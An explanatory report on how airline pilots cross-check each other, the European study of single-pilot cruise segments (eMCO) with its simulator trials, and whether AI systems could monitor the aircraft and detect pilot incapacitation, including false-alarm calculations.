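A second pilot can also cause an accident. *Cross-Checking Process* lists a May 2022 case in which an Airbus A319 was about to leave the ground at Chongqing. The pilot who wasn't flying, distracted by a loose object that moved unexpectedly, pushed a rudder pedal by mistake. The aircraft veered off the runway, lost both engines and caught fire, though the evacuation caused only a few minor injuries. A fair baseline would subtract the errors second pilots introduce from the ones they catch.

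### Why the checks fail

Many checks fail because pilots see what they expect to see. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes a captain who prepares the cockpit from memory and ends with a quick glance at a panel of six switches and two selectors, where everything appears to be in its usual position. When the first officer reads out "Pressurization?", the captain looks at one selector and answers "Set". Neither the preparation nor the checklist catches a wrong setting elsewhere on the panel.

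In August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 took off with its pressurisation control set to manual, apparently left that way by maintenance staff. The pilots had missed the setting while preparing the cockpit and again on two checklists. During the climb, they apparently mistook the cabin-altitude warning for a different alarm and kept climbing until they passed out from lack of oxygen. All 121 people on board died. Each of the three checks was a separate chance to find the error, but the same pilots made them all, probably expecting the switch to be in its usual position each time.

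Dismukes and Berman offer two explanations for such lapses, which they call plausible but somewhat speculative because they didn't interview the crews. A pilot who has set the same switch on hundreds of flights may confuse a memory of an earlier flight with today's. Or the pilot may look directly at the switch and see it in the expected position even when it isn't. An article from the Flight Safety Foundation reports that NASA's eye-tracking studies found pilots doing this. Checking habits can also decay without anyone noticing, because the switch is nearly always set correctly, so a careless check usually gives the same answer as a careful one.

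Interruptions cause a different kind of failure, because a pilot who postpones an item has to remember it later, perhaps with nothing in view as a reminder. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes found that 75 of 1,299 incident reports by pilots, about 6%, described failures of memory. They attribute these to how memory normally works in routine tasks, not to a lack of skill. An interruption can also cause a checklist to fail. *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) reports that in 5 of 27 US accidents attributed mainly to crew error between 1987 and 2001, crews forgot a flight-critical task and the associated checklist didn't catch it.

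Pilots are good at noticing when a colleague misses a whole checklist. In Berman's 60 flights, a pilot failed to call for a checklist 13 times, and the other pilot suggested it in 10 of those cases.

The pilots' ranks also affect how often they correct each other. When monitoring, captains caught 27.9% of the flying pilot's deviations, while first officers caught 12.1%. The observations can't show whether first officers noticed less or spoke up less. Dismukes and Berman cite simulator studies in which first officers tended to hint at errors, while captains gave commands. First officers were also less likely to challenge an error if doing so would embarrass the captain. But both ranks most often said they stayed silent because the error seemed too minor to mention.

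The accident record is consistent with weak monitoring by first officers. In more than 80% of the NTSB's accidents, the captain was flying and the first officer was monitoring, although pilots normally share the flying about equally. *Flight Crew Teamwork and Decision-Making*, a thesis from City, University of London, found that most serious events from 2000 to 2020 also happened while the captain was flying.

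The imbalance has possible explanations other than deference. Captains may choose to fly when the weather is bad, and a captain who is flying has less attention left for decisions. In a NASA simulator experiment that the NTSB cites, captains took longer to decide to shut down a failing engine when they were also flying. The NTSB drew no conclusion from the imbalance.

Pilots who don't know each other may also work together less well. Of the 15 accidents for which the NTSB had the relevant information, 11 happened on the pilots' first day together. Berman saw an average of 22.4 deviations per flight when pilots first flew together and 14.2 on other flights, but the first figure comes from only eight flights.

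Finally, one problem can absorb both pilots. Berman watched a crew miss a message about the fuel system while they were planning a route around bad weather. *Cross-Checking Process* lists another case, in which a Boeing 737 took off from Bristol in March 2024 with much less thrust than its crew intended. The automatic throttle had disconnected as they set take-off power, neither pilot recognised that it had failed to re-engage, and neither made the thrust check due at 80 knots. The aircraft crossed the end of the runway at a height of about 10 feet.

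Shared training may make this worse. *Solving the brittleness problem* (Mohrmann, 2026) argues that airline crews perform very well in situations their procedures cover and poorly when the situation is ambiguous. If so, a second pilot with the same training may be as confused as the first. The paper mainly proposes a new model of the pilot's role and illustrates it with past accidents, so it is weaker evidence than the counts.

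### Which of these failures would a machine escape?

Half of the captains in the accidents the NTSB studied had been awake for more than 12 hours, and the crews who had been awake longest made more errors. Fatigue and boredom don't affect a machine, which can repeat a check thousands of times without becoming less thorough.

Expectation can also affect an AI's checks, depending on how the AI is built. Software that reads a switch's position from a sensor isn't influenced by where the switch was set on earlier flights. But if the switch has no sensor, the system has to use a camera, rely on what the pilot reports or infer the setting from other data. An AI that inferred the setting from what crews usually do would repeat the human mistake, most likely when the setting was unusual.

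Interruptions should be easier for a computer to handle, since it can hold an unfinished item in memory for as long as necessary. The developers still have to decide when it should remind the pilot, because a badly timed reminder could make the pilot look down at the wrong moment. Berman recorded 31 checklists that pilots started at a bad time, including one that had the first officer looking down as the aircraft taxied towards a runway intersection.

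Developers of an AI crew member have to choose how large a deviation it will report, much as a first officer judges what is worth mentioning, although embarrassment won't keep the AI from speaking up. Sarter and colleagues cite research showing that only 12% of flights fully followed the published path and heights on one type of arrival route. Many of the deviations were intentional, and controllers had asked for some of them. A system that reported every deviation would interrupt most of these arrivals, but one set to report fewer might leave out a deviation that mattered.

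A computer can also monitor the fuel while both pilots are thinking about the weather, if it has the data and its developers gave it that task. The pilots still have to notice and understand its warnings. On the Helios flight, the aircraft detected the problem and sounded a warning, but the crew misunderstood it. A spoken message naming the cabin pressure might have been clearer, but the pilots would still have had to take it in while dealing with another fault.

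Counting caught deviations would be a poor way to compare an AI system with a human crew. A system that made every "one thousand to go" callout on time would remove the most common deviation in Berman's data but rarely change the outcome of a flight, because the autopilot nearly always levels off correctly. It could also check an approach against the airline's numerical limits for speed and path, where crews left much room for improvement. Recognising that the captain should already have diverted is harder, and may be among the hardest tasks to automate, because the system would need to know the plan, the fuel, the weather and the alternatives. People also did poorly at this kind of task, correcting only 3 of the 57 lapses in planning for contingencies in Berman's flights.

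## What is lost when one pilot leaves the cockpit?

One pilot alone may not do as well as two, even though two pilots miss many of each other's errors. In extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), one pilot would stay at the controls in cruise while the other slept, and the two would fly the rest of the flight together. The longest flights now carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting. Aircraft manufacturers suggested to EASA that two pilots might be enough.

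EASA commissioned a study of whether this would give an equivalent level of safety, meaning that it would be at least as safe as the way of operating it replaces. The Dutch aerospace centre NLR led the work, and its German counterpart DLR ran the simulator experiments. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) brought the results together in June 2025. The European Union paid for the study, but the conclusions are the researchers' own and don't bind EASA.

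### The manufacturers' case

The manufacturers argue that airliners already have enough automation for one pilot to manage long stretches of cruise, given some new systems, procedures and training. A solo segment could begin only with the autopilot engaged, no serious failure, and no trouble expected from weather or airspace. If any of these conditions changed, or if the work became too much for one person, the pilot flying would end the segment and wake the other pilot. New equipment would monitor the pilot flying for incapacitation and keep the aircraft stable if that pilot collapsed. Airbus, Dassault and Embraer joined the study's consultation group, according to *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025).

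Existing practice gives some support to the idea of leaving one pilot alone in the cockpit. European rules already allow "controlled rest", in which one pilot naps for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. The solo segments that manufacturers propose would last up to 150 minutes, including the time to wake up and take a briefing. Some small jets, such as the Cessna Citation 525 and the Pilatus PC-24, are approved to fly with a single pilot for the whole flight. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, point out that regulators accept this partly because a crash would kill fewer people.

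They also cite American accident data from 1980 to 1989 that show how much a second pilot can help. In charter and other on-demand flying, 32 cases of pilot incapacitation led to 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases over the same period, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely each time. An eMCO flight would still have a second pilot on board, but that pilot might be asleep when the first became incapacitated.

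The financial case depends on how long regulators allow two pilots to work. Zon and Roelen expected no real savings under the present limits on flying hours and found no sign that regulators planned to relax them. If regulators did relax them, and a flight relied on rest periods to stay within legal working hours, waking a resting pilot early might make the destination unreachable. Pilots in the study already expected to feel pressure not to wake a colleague, especially the captain, and feared that this would add to it.

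### How the researchers looked for gaps

The researchers first described how two pilots handle about two dozen situations in cruise, from a routine radio call to a fire. They then worked out what would change in each situation if one pilot were resting. Their evidence came from published research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and the two simulator experiments. This method can reveal a missing safeguard, but it can't show how often the gap would lead to a crash, because the researchers didn't estimate accident probabilities.

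A sudden loss of cabin pressure is one of the harder situations. At 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act usefully. The pilot flying can put on an oxygen mask at once, and Zon and Roelen assumed that an aircraft suitable for eMCO would start its emergency descent automatically. But the resting pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask, possibly within 15 seconds. The researchers couldn't say whether that was feasible.

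The pilot flying would also have to stay strapped in for the whole segment in case of turbulence, so they couldn't use the toilet. Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between toilet breaks on average, which is less than the full 150 minutes. A pilot who couldn't wait would have to hand over to someone who had only just woken up.

### Alone at the controls

Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”*, tested five two-pilot crews in DLR's Airbus A320 simulator in Braunschweig. The pilots arrived at 3 a.m. after about three and a half hours' sleep and began the simulated flight at 6 a.m. Half an hour later, the first officer went to sleep in the cockpit seat with a mask and earplugs, and the captain flew alone. Two crews completed the full 150-minute segment. For the other three, the researchers ended it after 67 minutes by announcing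 that the destination airport had closed.

While alone, the captains rated their workload at or below the middle of a five-point scale, where the midpoint meant a comfortable, busy pace. Staying alert was harder. Four of the five reported high fatigue during the segment, which Zon and Roelen give as 80% of crews. After 90 minutes alone, the two who flew the full segment averaged 8.5 on a nine-point sleepiness scale and 6 on a seven-point boredom scale. Several captains believed they had briefly nodded off.

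It isn't clear how much of this came from being alone. No crew flew the same route with both pilots awake, so the captains might have become just as tired with a colleague beside them. They had slept badly, and under the rules of the experiment they weren't allowed coffee or food, which they would normally have used to stay awake. Some also moved about less or made fewer calls to avoid disturbing the sleeper. One captain became less tired after the first officer returned and attributed this partly to having company again, but the other captain who completed the segment felt no better.

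One captain suggested that in an emergency, the pilot flying might be a bigger problem after a long spell alone than the pilot who had just woken up. The two problems can also occur together. A tired pilot needs a second person's checks more, and under eMCO that person would be recovering from sleep.

### Waking the second pilot

Sleep inertia is the grogginess and impaired thinking that follow waking. Earlier research indicates that it can last up to 35 minutes, and people are poor judges of when they have recovered. EASA's guidance on controlled rest therefore adds 20 minutes after a nap before the pilot may take control again.

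An emergency may not allow that much time. Fischer and colleagues simulated an engine fire three minutes after the announcement that the airport had closed, when the first officers in the interrupted segments had been awake for about four minutes. The two crews that completed their segments faced the same fire 40 minutes after the segment ended. The table gives the average time from the start of the fire to each step.

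| Step | Interrupted segment (three crews) | Completed segment (two crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Affected engine set to idle | 0.5 minutes | 0.9 minutes |
| Fire button pushed | 1.0 minutes | 0.9 minutes |
| First extinguisher released | 1.2 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
| Second extinguisher released | 2.0 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| Fire warning cleared | 6.1 minutes | 2.3 minutes |

The crews were about equally fast at the urgent steps. The difference in the last row comes largely from one crew that took 11 minutes on a step Fischer and colleagues don't consider time-critical.

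The similar times are weaker evidence for eMCO than they look. In one of the three interrupted crews, the first officer judged himself unfit to act, so the captain did both pilots' tasks and checked his own work as best he could. His times show that a captain could manage the fire alone, but not that a newly woken colleague could help. A crew can also be fast without properly checking its actions.

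Conditions were also fairly easy for the pilots who slept. In the two interrupted crews with usable sleep recordings, the first officers had slept for an average of 38 minutes and woke from light sleep. Waking from deep sleep, or in the middle of the night, would probably have affected them more. They were already awake and in their seats when the fire started. The comparison crews had also flown a solo segment, so the experiment can't show how either group would have performed against a crew that stayed together.

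Fischer and colleagues planned to have ten crews visit twice, once for each condition. After ten months of recruiting, they had five crews for one visit each, too few for statistical tests. They suspected that the early start, the lack of pay and the political sensitivity of eMCO had discouraged pilots from taking part.

Crews in the interrupted segments said that coming together as a team again was difficult and took longer than usual. The first officers were sleepy and had also missed the past hour of the flight. Some of this may be fixable, because according to Zon and Roelen the researchers hadn't given the crews a specific procedure for the briefing after a rest. After the airport closed, one captain deliberately slowed down to give his colleague time to wake up. He later wondered whether eMCO might lead pilots to make unsafe decisions of this kind without intending to.

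### Decisions made alone

The second experiment tested decisions more directly. Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, put nine crews through two scenarios each in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. The junior pilot, usually a first officer, flew while the captain, supposedly resting, waited awake in a briefing room or at the coffee bar. Everyone knew that events would cut the planned 150-minute segment short. To imitate sleep inertia, the procedure barred returning captains from acting or taking part in decisions until 15 minutes after the call, though they could watch and be briefed.

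In the first scenario, a passenger fell ill on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires. The cabin crew's reports were designed to confuse, describing the passenger as dizzy, then unconscious, then better, and finally in urgent need of a hospital. Meanwhile, the weather was closing Lisbon, the most likely airport for a diversion. Four of the pilots flying called the captain back after the first or second report because they expected the work to increase. The other five waited until the last report, when a diversion was unavoidable.

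One of those five chose Lisbon, overlooking that it had closed. The crew noticed the mistake only after the captain returned and the two pilots reviewed the decision together, and they changed the destination to Faro. The error would have lost them a few minutes in the simulator, but it could have caused more trouble if they had discovered it on the approach.

Niedermeier and Buch give two slightly different accounts of how the crew found the error. In one, the captain led a discussion that exposed it. In the other, the first officer found it himself while explaining his decision to the captain. If the second account is right, having another pilot in the cockpit helps partly because the first pilot has to explain the plan to someone. Some pilots in the experiment tried to get this benefit alone by talking through the problem aloud.

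Another crew made the same mistake even with two pilots in the cockpit. The first officer had called for help early, and the captain was the first to propose Lisbon, without noticing the closure. The crew eventually chose Rabat. A second pilot therefore gives a crew another chance to catch such an error but doesn't stop either pilot from making it.

The second scenario was a flight from Munich to San Francisco on which one hydraulic system overheated. The pilot flying had to shut it down and call the captain. As the captain sat down, a second system began to fail, leaving the aircraft on its electrical backup. All nine pilots flying carried out the required actions correctly on their own, with the autopilot still available. Their median rating for mental demand during this phase was 7.9 out of 10, compared with 3.0 in the medical scenario. Ratings ranged from 0 to 10, with two pilots at each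 extreme.

The returning captains caught up better than the researchers had expected. They generally rated their own awareness of the situation higher than the pilots flying rated theirs, and most said the aircraft's status displays made the failures easy to understand. This supports the manufacturers' view that good displays can help a resting pilot rejoin the flight. However, these captains had been drinking coffee, not sleeping, and a high rating doesn't prove that a pilot has understood everything.

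Hardly anyone found the 15-minute wait realistic. In 11 of the 18 runs, the captain began entering data, calculating the landing distance or taking part in decisions before it was over. Some captains argued that adrenaline would wake them sooner, but pilots are unreliable judges of their own sleep inertia. It's also hard for a captain, who is responsible for the flight, to sit and watch while a first officer deals with an emergency.

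The first officers had to choose between deciding on a diversion alone and losing time waiting for the captain. One kept flying towards Iceland so that the captain could take part in the decision, even though the aircraft was displaying an instruction to land as soon as possible and airports in Britain were getting further away. Others decided without the captain. In their summary, Niedermeier and Buch count eight such runs and four in which the crew later changed the decision, but they describe fewer of both in their accounts of the individual scenarios. The captains said afterwards that they would want to be involved.

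### The missing cross-check

Nearly all of the A350 pilots worried about losing the second pilot's monitoring and cross-checks. In one of their examples, which resembles the altitude slip described earlier, a pilot reads a controller's heading instruction back correctly but sets the wrong heading on the autopilot. During a solo segment, nobody else in the cockpit has heard the instruction. If it arrives as text over a data link, the pilot can reread it, but the same pilot is still doing the checking, and some regions have no data-link coverage.

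In Zon and Roelen's scenarios, an unexpected change of speed, a fuel leak, an engine failure and a detour around a storm all require actions or decisions that a second pilot would normally check. They concluded that a single-pilot flight would be equally safe only if an aircraft system or a procedure provided these checks instead. They thought a system could do this for some predictable tasks, but not for every task and decision with current technology. For the rest, the pilot flying would have to check his or her own work, which is unreliable because whatever caused the error may also affect the check. They identified no technical or procedural solution that made up for the missing pilot.

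The simulator results suggest that a system could help first by flagging closed airports. Closures are recorded in notices, so software with the latest ones could have flagged Lisbon immediately. Several pilots asked for a more ambitious system that would propose diversion airports based on the weather, the runways and any failures on the aircraft, giving a pilot flying alone a second opinion. Niedermeier and Buch also recommend automatic checks before actions that a pilot can't undo. Engine shutdown is an obvious action to check.

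One existing system did catch an error. Just after the first hydraulic failure, a pilot accidentally disconnected the autopilot, noticed because an alarm sounded, and re-engaged it. This error was easy to detect because the autopilot's own state was enough to trigger the alarm.

The landing calculations were a harder case. After the double hydraulic failure, three of the nine crews calculated the landing distance without the thrust reversers, which still worked. By that calculation, every nearby runway was too short, so the crews accepted about an hour of extra flying in a damaged aircraft. Niedermeier and Buch couldn't establish whether the crews had forgotten the reversers or left them out to be cautious. A system that checked only the arithmetic would have found no error. A useful system would have had to flag the missing reversers and compare the risk of landing on a shorter runway with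 the risk of staying in the air.

Zon and Roelen require any replacement to protect against errors at least as well as a second pilot does, but the study didn't measure how well a second pilot does this. It depends heavily on the task, since the crews Berman observed caught most errors on the autopilot's control panel but very few lapses in planning. A system that checks panel settings would therefore have to meet a high standard, while even a mediocre adviser on diversions might improve on what crews do now, provided that pilots didn't trust it too much.

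### How far the conclusion reaches

Zon and Roelen conclude that equivalent safety between eMCO and normal two-pilot flying "can currently not be demonstrated". Their main reasons are sleep inertia, the missing cross-check and the difficulty of detecting a pilot's incapacitation with equipment. They didn't show that eMCO would cause more accidents, and their experiments were too small to do so.

The manufacturers had also withheld details of the systems they were developing. Zon and Roelen repeatedly write that they had too little information to estimate how well a system would support the crew's briefings. They also lacked information about the equipment for monitoring the pilot. The experiments used simulators of the A320 and A350 as they fly today, without the additions the manufacturers have in mind. One of the manufacturers may have a good answer to some of these problems. But a manufacturer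 that wants approval has to demonstrate that its design is safe, and keeping the system from independent researchers does little to help it do that.

Other features of the experiments may have made eMCO look better than it is. The A350 captains hadn't really slept, and the A320 first officers slept in the early morning rather than in the middle of the night. Pilots also said that the double hydraulic failure would have been much harder to manage in an older Airbus such as the A330 or A340, whose automation copes less well with failures.

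The study included no AI crew member, so it is evidence only about leaving a seat empty, not about having a machine take over some of that seat's duties. An AI system would at least have been running for the whole segment. It could keep a record of events, brief the returning pilot, and check some settings in the first minutes of an emergency, when a sleeping colleague is least able to help. These experiments did not show that any of this works, and the pilot flying would still be tired. A decision like the diversion over the Atlantic would be a harder test, because a useful colleague has to notice which assumption is wrong.

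The European experiments also lacked a normal two-pilot crew for comparison, but an earlier American study included one. *An Assessment of Reduced Crew and Single Pilot Operations in Commercial Transport Aircraft Operations* (Bailey et al., 2017) compared airline pilots flying in pairs and alone in a motion simulator at NASA's Langley Research Center, both in normal flight and after system failures. The pilots overcame the failures in every crew arrangement, but when flying alone they had a significantly higher workload and rated both safety and their own performance as significantly worse. They too used the cockpit equipment of the day, so the comparison measures what a second pilot adds in existing airliners, not what one pilot might manage in a better-equipped cockpit.

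## How well can an AI monitor the flight and the pilot?

An AI that took over the second pilot's monitoring would have to watch both the aircraft and the person flying it. For each, it would have to sense what is happening, compare that with what should be happening, decide whether the difference matters, and tell the pilot in time.

In the altitude example, the controller clears an aircraft at 12,000 feet down to 8,000 and the pilot sets 6,000. The selected altitude is easy to read because the aircraft's computers already hold it as a number. The clearance is harder to capture because it usually arrives as speech over a noisy radio. Comparing the two numbers is trivial, but the monitor needs the current clearance, and the controller may have replaced the original or added a condition, such as crossing a certain point no lower than 10,000 feet. A difference may also be temporary, since a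 pilot turning the knob down to 8,000 passes through other values on the way. At 1,500 feet per minute, the aircraft takes 2 minutes 40 seconds to descend to 8,000 feet, so a monitor could wait ten seconds for the pilot to finish and still alert the pilot early enough.

If each of the four steps worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, the monitor would catch about 81% of wrong settings. On the 60 airline flights that Berman observed, somebody corrected 78% of the errors on the autopilot's control panel. Such a monitor might therefore do little better than crews already do.

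### Where the expected state comes from

A conventional warning compares one measurement, such as airspeed or cabin pressure, with a preset limit. Engineers can test it thoroughly around that limit, and pilots can learn exactly what it means. It also needs no information about the plan, because losing cabin pressure at 35,000 feet is an emergency under any plan. When the limit is this clear, a machine can also act on the warning. *D-5 Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024), part of the European eMCO study, lists systems from Airbus, Dassault and Garmin that monitor cabin pressure and start an emergency descent automatically.

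A fixed limit is no help with the altitude setting, because 6,000 feet is wrong only in relation to the clearance.

A monitor trained on past flights could predict how much fuel an aircraft should have left, given its weight, altitude and the wind. It could then report a growing shortfall long before the tanks reached the low-fuel limit. *Honeywell Enhancing Airplane State Awareness (EASA) Project*, which is unrelated to the European agency, describes two related prototypes. One looks for anomalies in the aircraft's data sources in real time, and the other helps pilots follow the current situation and anticipate what comes next. Pilots tried both in a full-motion simulator at NASA Langley, in an early evaluation meant to improve the designs.

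A monitor trained on past flights learns what crews usually do, which may differ from what they should do. It might flag a detour around a storm, which is unusual but correct. Crews in Berman's study missed the "one thousand to go" callout about a third of the time, so a monitor trained on their flights might classify the omission as normal.

A language-based monitor can work out what the flight is supposed to do from the controller's instructions, the crew's briefing, the airline's procedures and notices about closed airports. An LLM could turn "descend to eight thousand, cross the beacon at or above ten" into two altitude limits and the point where the limit changes. Ordinary software could then compare those limits with the autopilot's settings. Because the LLM only interprets the instruction, its mistakes would be limited to that step, and the monitor can display the interpretation for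 the pilot to check.

*Implementation of Human–AI Teaming in the Single Pilot Operations Era* (Pechlivanis, Ziakkas and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar role for AI co-pilots, which would flag inconsistencies between the state of the aircraft and the pilot's intent. The experimental evidence it cites is about how pilots phrase requests to an AI assistant. Structured requests raised the average score for task success from 2.8 to 4.6. This is useful for an AI that advises on request, but it doesn't show whether an AI can catch an error the pilot hasn't noticed, such as a wrong altitude setting, because the pilot wouldn't make a request about it.

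### Faults that look normal

Some faults trigger no warning and produce believable data. Zon and Roelen consider these the hardest to detect and give a false satellite position as an example. Detecting them depends on the pilot's training, experience and alertness.

In satellite spoofing, a transmitter imitates the satellites' signals, and the aircraft's receiver calculates a false position. The receiver is working properly, so it reports no failure. If the false position drifts slowly to the left of the route, the autopilot steers right to correct it. The aircraft leaves its route while the map shows it on course, so a monitor that measured only the distance between the displayed position and the route would detect no error.

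To detect a false satellite position, the monitor needs a position from a source that the false signals haven't affected. It could use ground radio beacons, or an inertial system that calculates movement from the aircraft's accelerations, provided that the system hasn't used satellite data to correct its position. But inertial positions drift over a long flight, so they will differ somewhat from the satellite position even when nothing is wrong. If the designer allows a difference of two miles, the monitor will miss a false position that pulls the aircraft one mile off course. Lowering the limit to half a mile would catch that error but would also cause a false alarm whenever ordinary drift exceeds half a mile.

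Better AI could narrow this range by predicting the normal drift more accurately, but it couldn't detect a fault that left no trace in the data it received.

### How many alarms are real?

Suppose a fault occurs on 1 flight in 10,000, and a monitor detects 99% of these faults and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of normal flights. Over a million flights, the monitor would detect about 99 of the 100 expected faults and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

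| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights with the fault | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Normal flights | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |

Only 99 of the 1,099 alarms, about 9%, are real. Although the monitor gives the right result on 99.9% of flights, a pilot who hears its alarm would be right to think there is probably no fault. Normal flights are so much more common than faulty ones that even a tiny error rate among them produces most of the alarms.

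The alarm is still very informative, because it raises the probability of a fault from 0.01% to 9%. When the monitor stays silent, only one in nearly a million flights has the fault.

A pilot who made 500 flights a year for 20 years would hear about ten false alarms and one real alarm from this monitor. By the time the real one came, the pilot might well have learned to expect a false alarm. A cockpit would have many monitors, and 20 as good as this one, with unrelated false alarms, would produce about ten false alarms a year. It would be natural for the pilot to respond more slowly, or to look first for a reason to dismiss the alarm.

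Reducing false alarms would raise the share of alarms that are real much more than detecting more faults would. With a tenth as many false alarms, the share would rise from 9.0% to about 50%. If the monitor instead detected every fault, the share would rise only to 9.1%.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common the problem is. In Berman's study, 4 of the 18 errors on the autopilot's panel went uncorrected, or one for every 15 flights. If a monitor with the same error rates looked for mistakes this common, about 99% of its alarms would be real. Keeping false alarms that rare would be difficult. Suppose a flight has 20 altitude clearances and the monitor mishears 1% of them, each time reporting a mismatch that doesn't exist. It would raise a false alarm on about 18% of flights, and fewer than a third of its alarms would be real.

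### Asking a question

Whether a 9% chance of a fault justifies an alarm depends on what the pilot has to do when the alarm sounds. If the procedure is to break off the landing, the monitor will cause about ten needless go-arounds for every useful one. If the pilot only has to reread the clearance, the ten needless checks will take perhaps a minute over a whole career.

A question requires the smaller response from the pilot, and it also brings in information that the monitor may lack, such as a new clearance it missed. Suppose the pilot responds to each question by checking an independent source, recognises 95% of the real faults, and wrongly confirms 2% of the false alarms. The pilot would then confirm about 94 of the 99 real faults and about 20 of the 1,000 false alarms. The probability that something is wrong rises from 9% before the question to about 82% once the pilot confirms a fault,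 which is high enough to justify a more disruptive response.

The calculation assumes that the pilot really checks, which depends partly on how the question is worded. A pilot asked "Confirm six thousand?" may just glance at the altitude window and say yes, whereas "What altitude are we cleared to?" makes the pilot recall the clearance or ask the controller. Because a question disrupts the pilot less than an alarm, the designer can also have the monitor ask on weaker evidence, though a monitor that asked about everything would soon become as tiresome as one that kept sounding alarms.

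Some situations, such as a sudden loss of cabin pressure, leave no time for the AI to question the pilot, who may also be too startled to answer. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) estimates that a sudden shock disrupts thinking for about 20 seconds, and describes a prototype assistant that directs a startled pilot to the instruments that matter. During that time, a short instruction is probably more useful than a question.

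### Noticing that a pilot is incapacitated

A pilot who doesn't answer a question or a challenge may be incapacitated. A seizure is easy to notice. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, also describes pilots who are disoriented or obstinate but "physically able and vocally responsive", and these are much harder to recognise.

Pilots don't always notice quickly when a colleague is incapacitated. In a 1971 study by Harper and colleagues that simulated subtle incapacitation, detection took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes, with an average of 1.5 minutes. Zon and Roelen conclude that a machine would need to detect incapacitation in about 90 seconds to provide an equivalent level of safety. But a single simulation from half a century ago is weak evidence for a standard, and a target based on the average doesn't account for the slower cases, which may matter most.

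Roelen and colleagues also surveyed about 6,300 European pilots on what had made them doubt a colleague's fitness to fly. Closed eyes were the most common sign, reported by 3,369 pilots, and 2,427 mentioned yawning. A camera could plausibly detect both. But 1,943 had noticed inappropriate actions or reactions, and 1,042 irrational professional behaviour. To recognise these, a machine would have to monitor the flight as well as the pilot's face, and compare the pilot's actions with what a sensible pilot would have done. A human colleague can also ask the pilot what is wrong and judge the answer.

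Each technical method covers part of the problem. The table draws mainly on the review by Roelen and colleagues.

| Method | What it can detect | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Camera or eye tracker | Drowsiness, sleep, changes in attention | Lighting, glasses, drooping eyelids or a turned head can spoil the measurement |
| Heart-rate sensor | A stopped heart, signs of stress or fatigue | Movement disturbs the signal and can cause false alerts |
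| Electrodes on the head | Sleep, reduced brain activity | Intrusive to wear and open to electromagnetic interference |
| Check on the pilot's inputs | Long inactivity, nonsensical inputs | Slow in cruise, when a healthy pilot has little to do |
| Response prompt | Failure to react | A confused pilot may still press the button |

Roelen and colleagues conclude that no single instrument can measure all aspects of incapacitation. They also say that a detector sensitive enough to respond quickly produces many false warnings, while one that avoids them may need several minutes to detect reliably that a pilot is asleep or even dead.

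The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) investigated a simple wrist sensor and found that a lack of wrist movement could reveal sleep lasting more than four or five minutes, but not sleepiness. In a related study, the CAA found that eye activity was a sensitive detector of sleepiness. However, the participants had fallen asleep on request, and a pilot struggling to stay awake may behave differently.

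Some airliners already check whether the pilots are active. A Boeing system monitors certain switches and displays the message "PILOT RESPONSE" if nobody has used them for a set time. It doesn't show the message below 20,000 feet, during a climb, or when the flaps are out. Airbus worked on a similar system in the early 2000s. A study with 28 pilots on 28 flights found that the pilots' inputs alone weren't enough to assess fatigue reliably, and that the system might also need to measure eye movements.

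More frequent prompts would detect a collapse sooner, but they would quickly become a burden. If the pilot has 30 seconds to answer and collapses at a random moment, a prompt every two minutes gives an average detection time of 90 seconds, but the pilot would have to answer 75 prompts over a 150-minute solo segment. Railways have long used a similar device, the dead man's switch, which a driver must keep operating to show that they are alert. Roelen and colleagues report that the repeated movement has caused muscle and joint problems, that drivers can come to operate the switch automatically, and that an incapacitated driver may keep a pedal pressed down, as happened in the 2003 Waterfall rail accident in Australia.

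Answering a question about the flight would test more than pressing a button, because the pilot has to understand the question. A pilot who answers "six thousand" when the clearance was 8,000 may have misheard, but if the pilot gives yesterday's destination, they need help. The questions would have to arise from the flight itself. Zon and Roelen considered having cabin crew regularly visit the cockpit with a list of questions, but doubted that the questions would stay effective if they were the same each time.

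False alarms are a particular problem here because pilots seldom collapse. Roelen and colleagues cite a medical incapacitation rate of up to 0.45 per million flight hours, or about one case per 900,000 solo segments of 150 minutes. If a detector caught 99% of cases and raised a false alarm on 0.1% of segments, only about one alarm in 900 would be real. That might be acceptable if the alarm only prompted the pilot to respond, or even if it woke the other pilot, but not if the system immediately took control and diverted the aircraft. A sensible design would therefore prompt the pilot first, then sound a louder alert, and take over only if other evidence also pointed to a collapse.

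Drowsiness is far more common than collapse. If pilots became drowsy on one solo segment in ten, about 99% of the alarms from a detector with the same error rates would be correct. A camera that is poor at detecting collapse could therefore still be reliable for detecting drowsiness.

### DARWIN and JARVIS

DARWIN, one of two European projects behind the most relevant recent trials, ran from June 2023 to May 2026 and brought together Honeywell, DLR, the aircraft maker Pipistrel and the air-traffic organisation Eurocontrol. Its aims include detecting pilot incapacitation and "replacing the second pair of eyes" that cross-checks the pilot, according to *Digital Assistants for Reducing Workload and Increasing collaboratioN*, a leaflet from the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the EU's air-traffic research partnership.

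Honeywell's part of DARWIN includes a camera that tracks the pilot's face. AIN's *Honeywell and Harmon Eyes Tackle Pilot Sleepiness in the Flight Deck* (2025) reports that the software processes blinking, eye closure, yawning and head posture every 30 seconds. It would therefore get about three readings in the 90 seconds that a human colleague takes. An algorithm then classifies the pilot as drowsy, asleep or otherwise incapacitated, and the system can sound an alarm. Zon and Roelen had questioned whether eye tracking would work reliably with sunglasses and in all lighting. AIN reports that sunglasses and hats didn't affect Honeywell's system.

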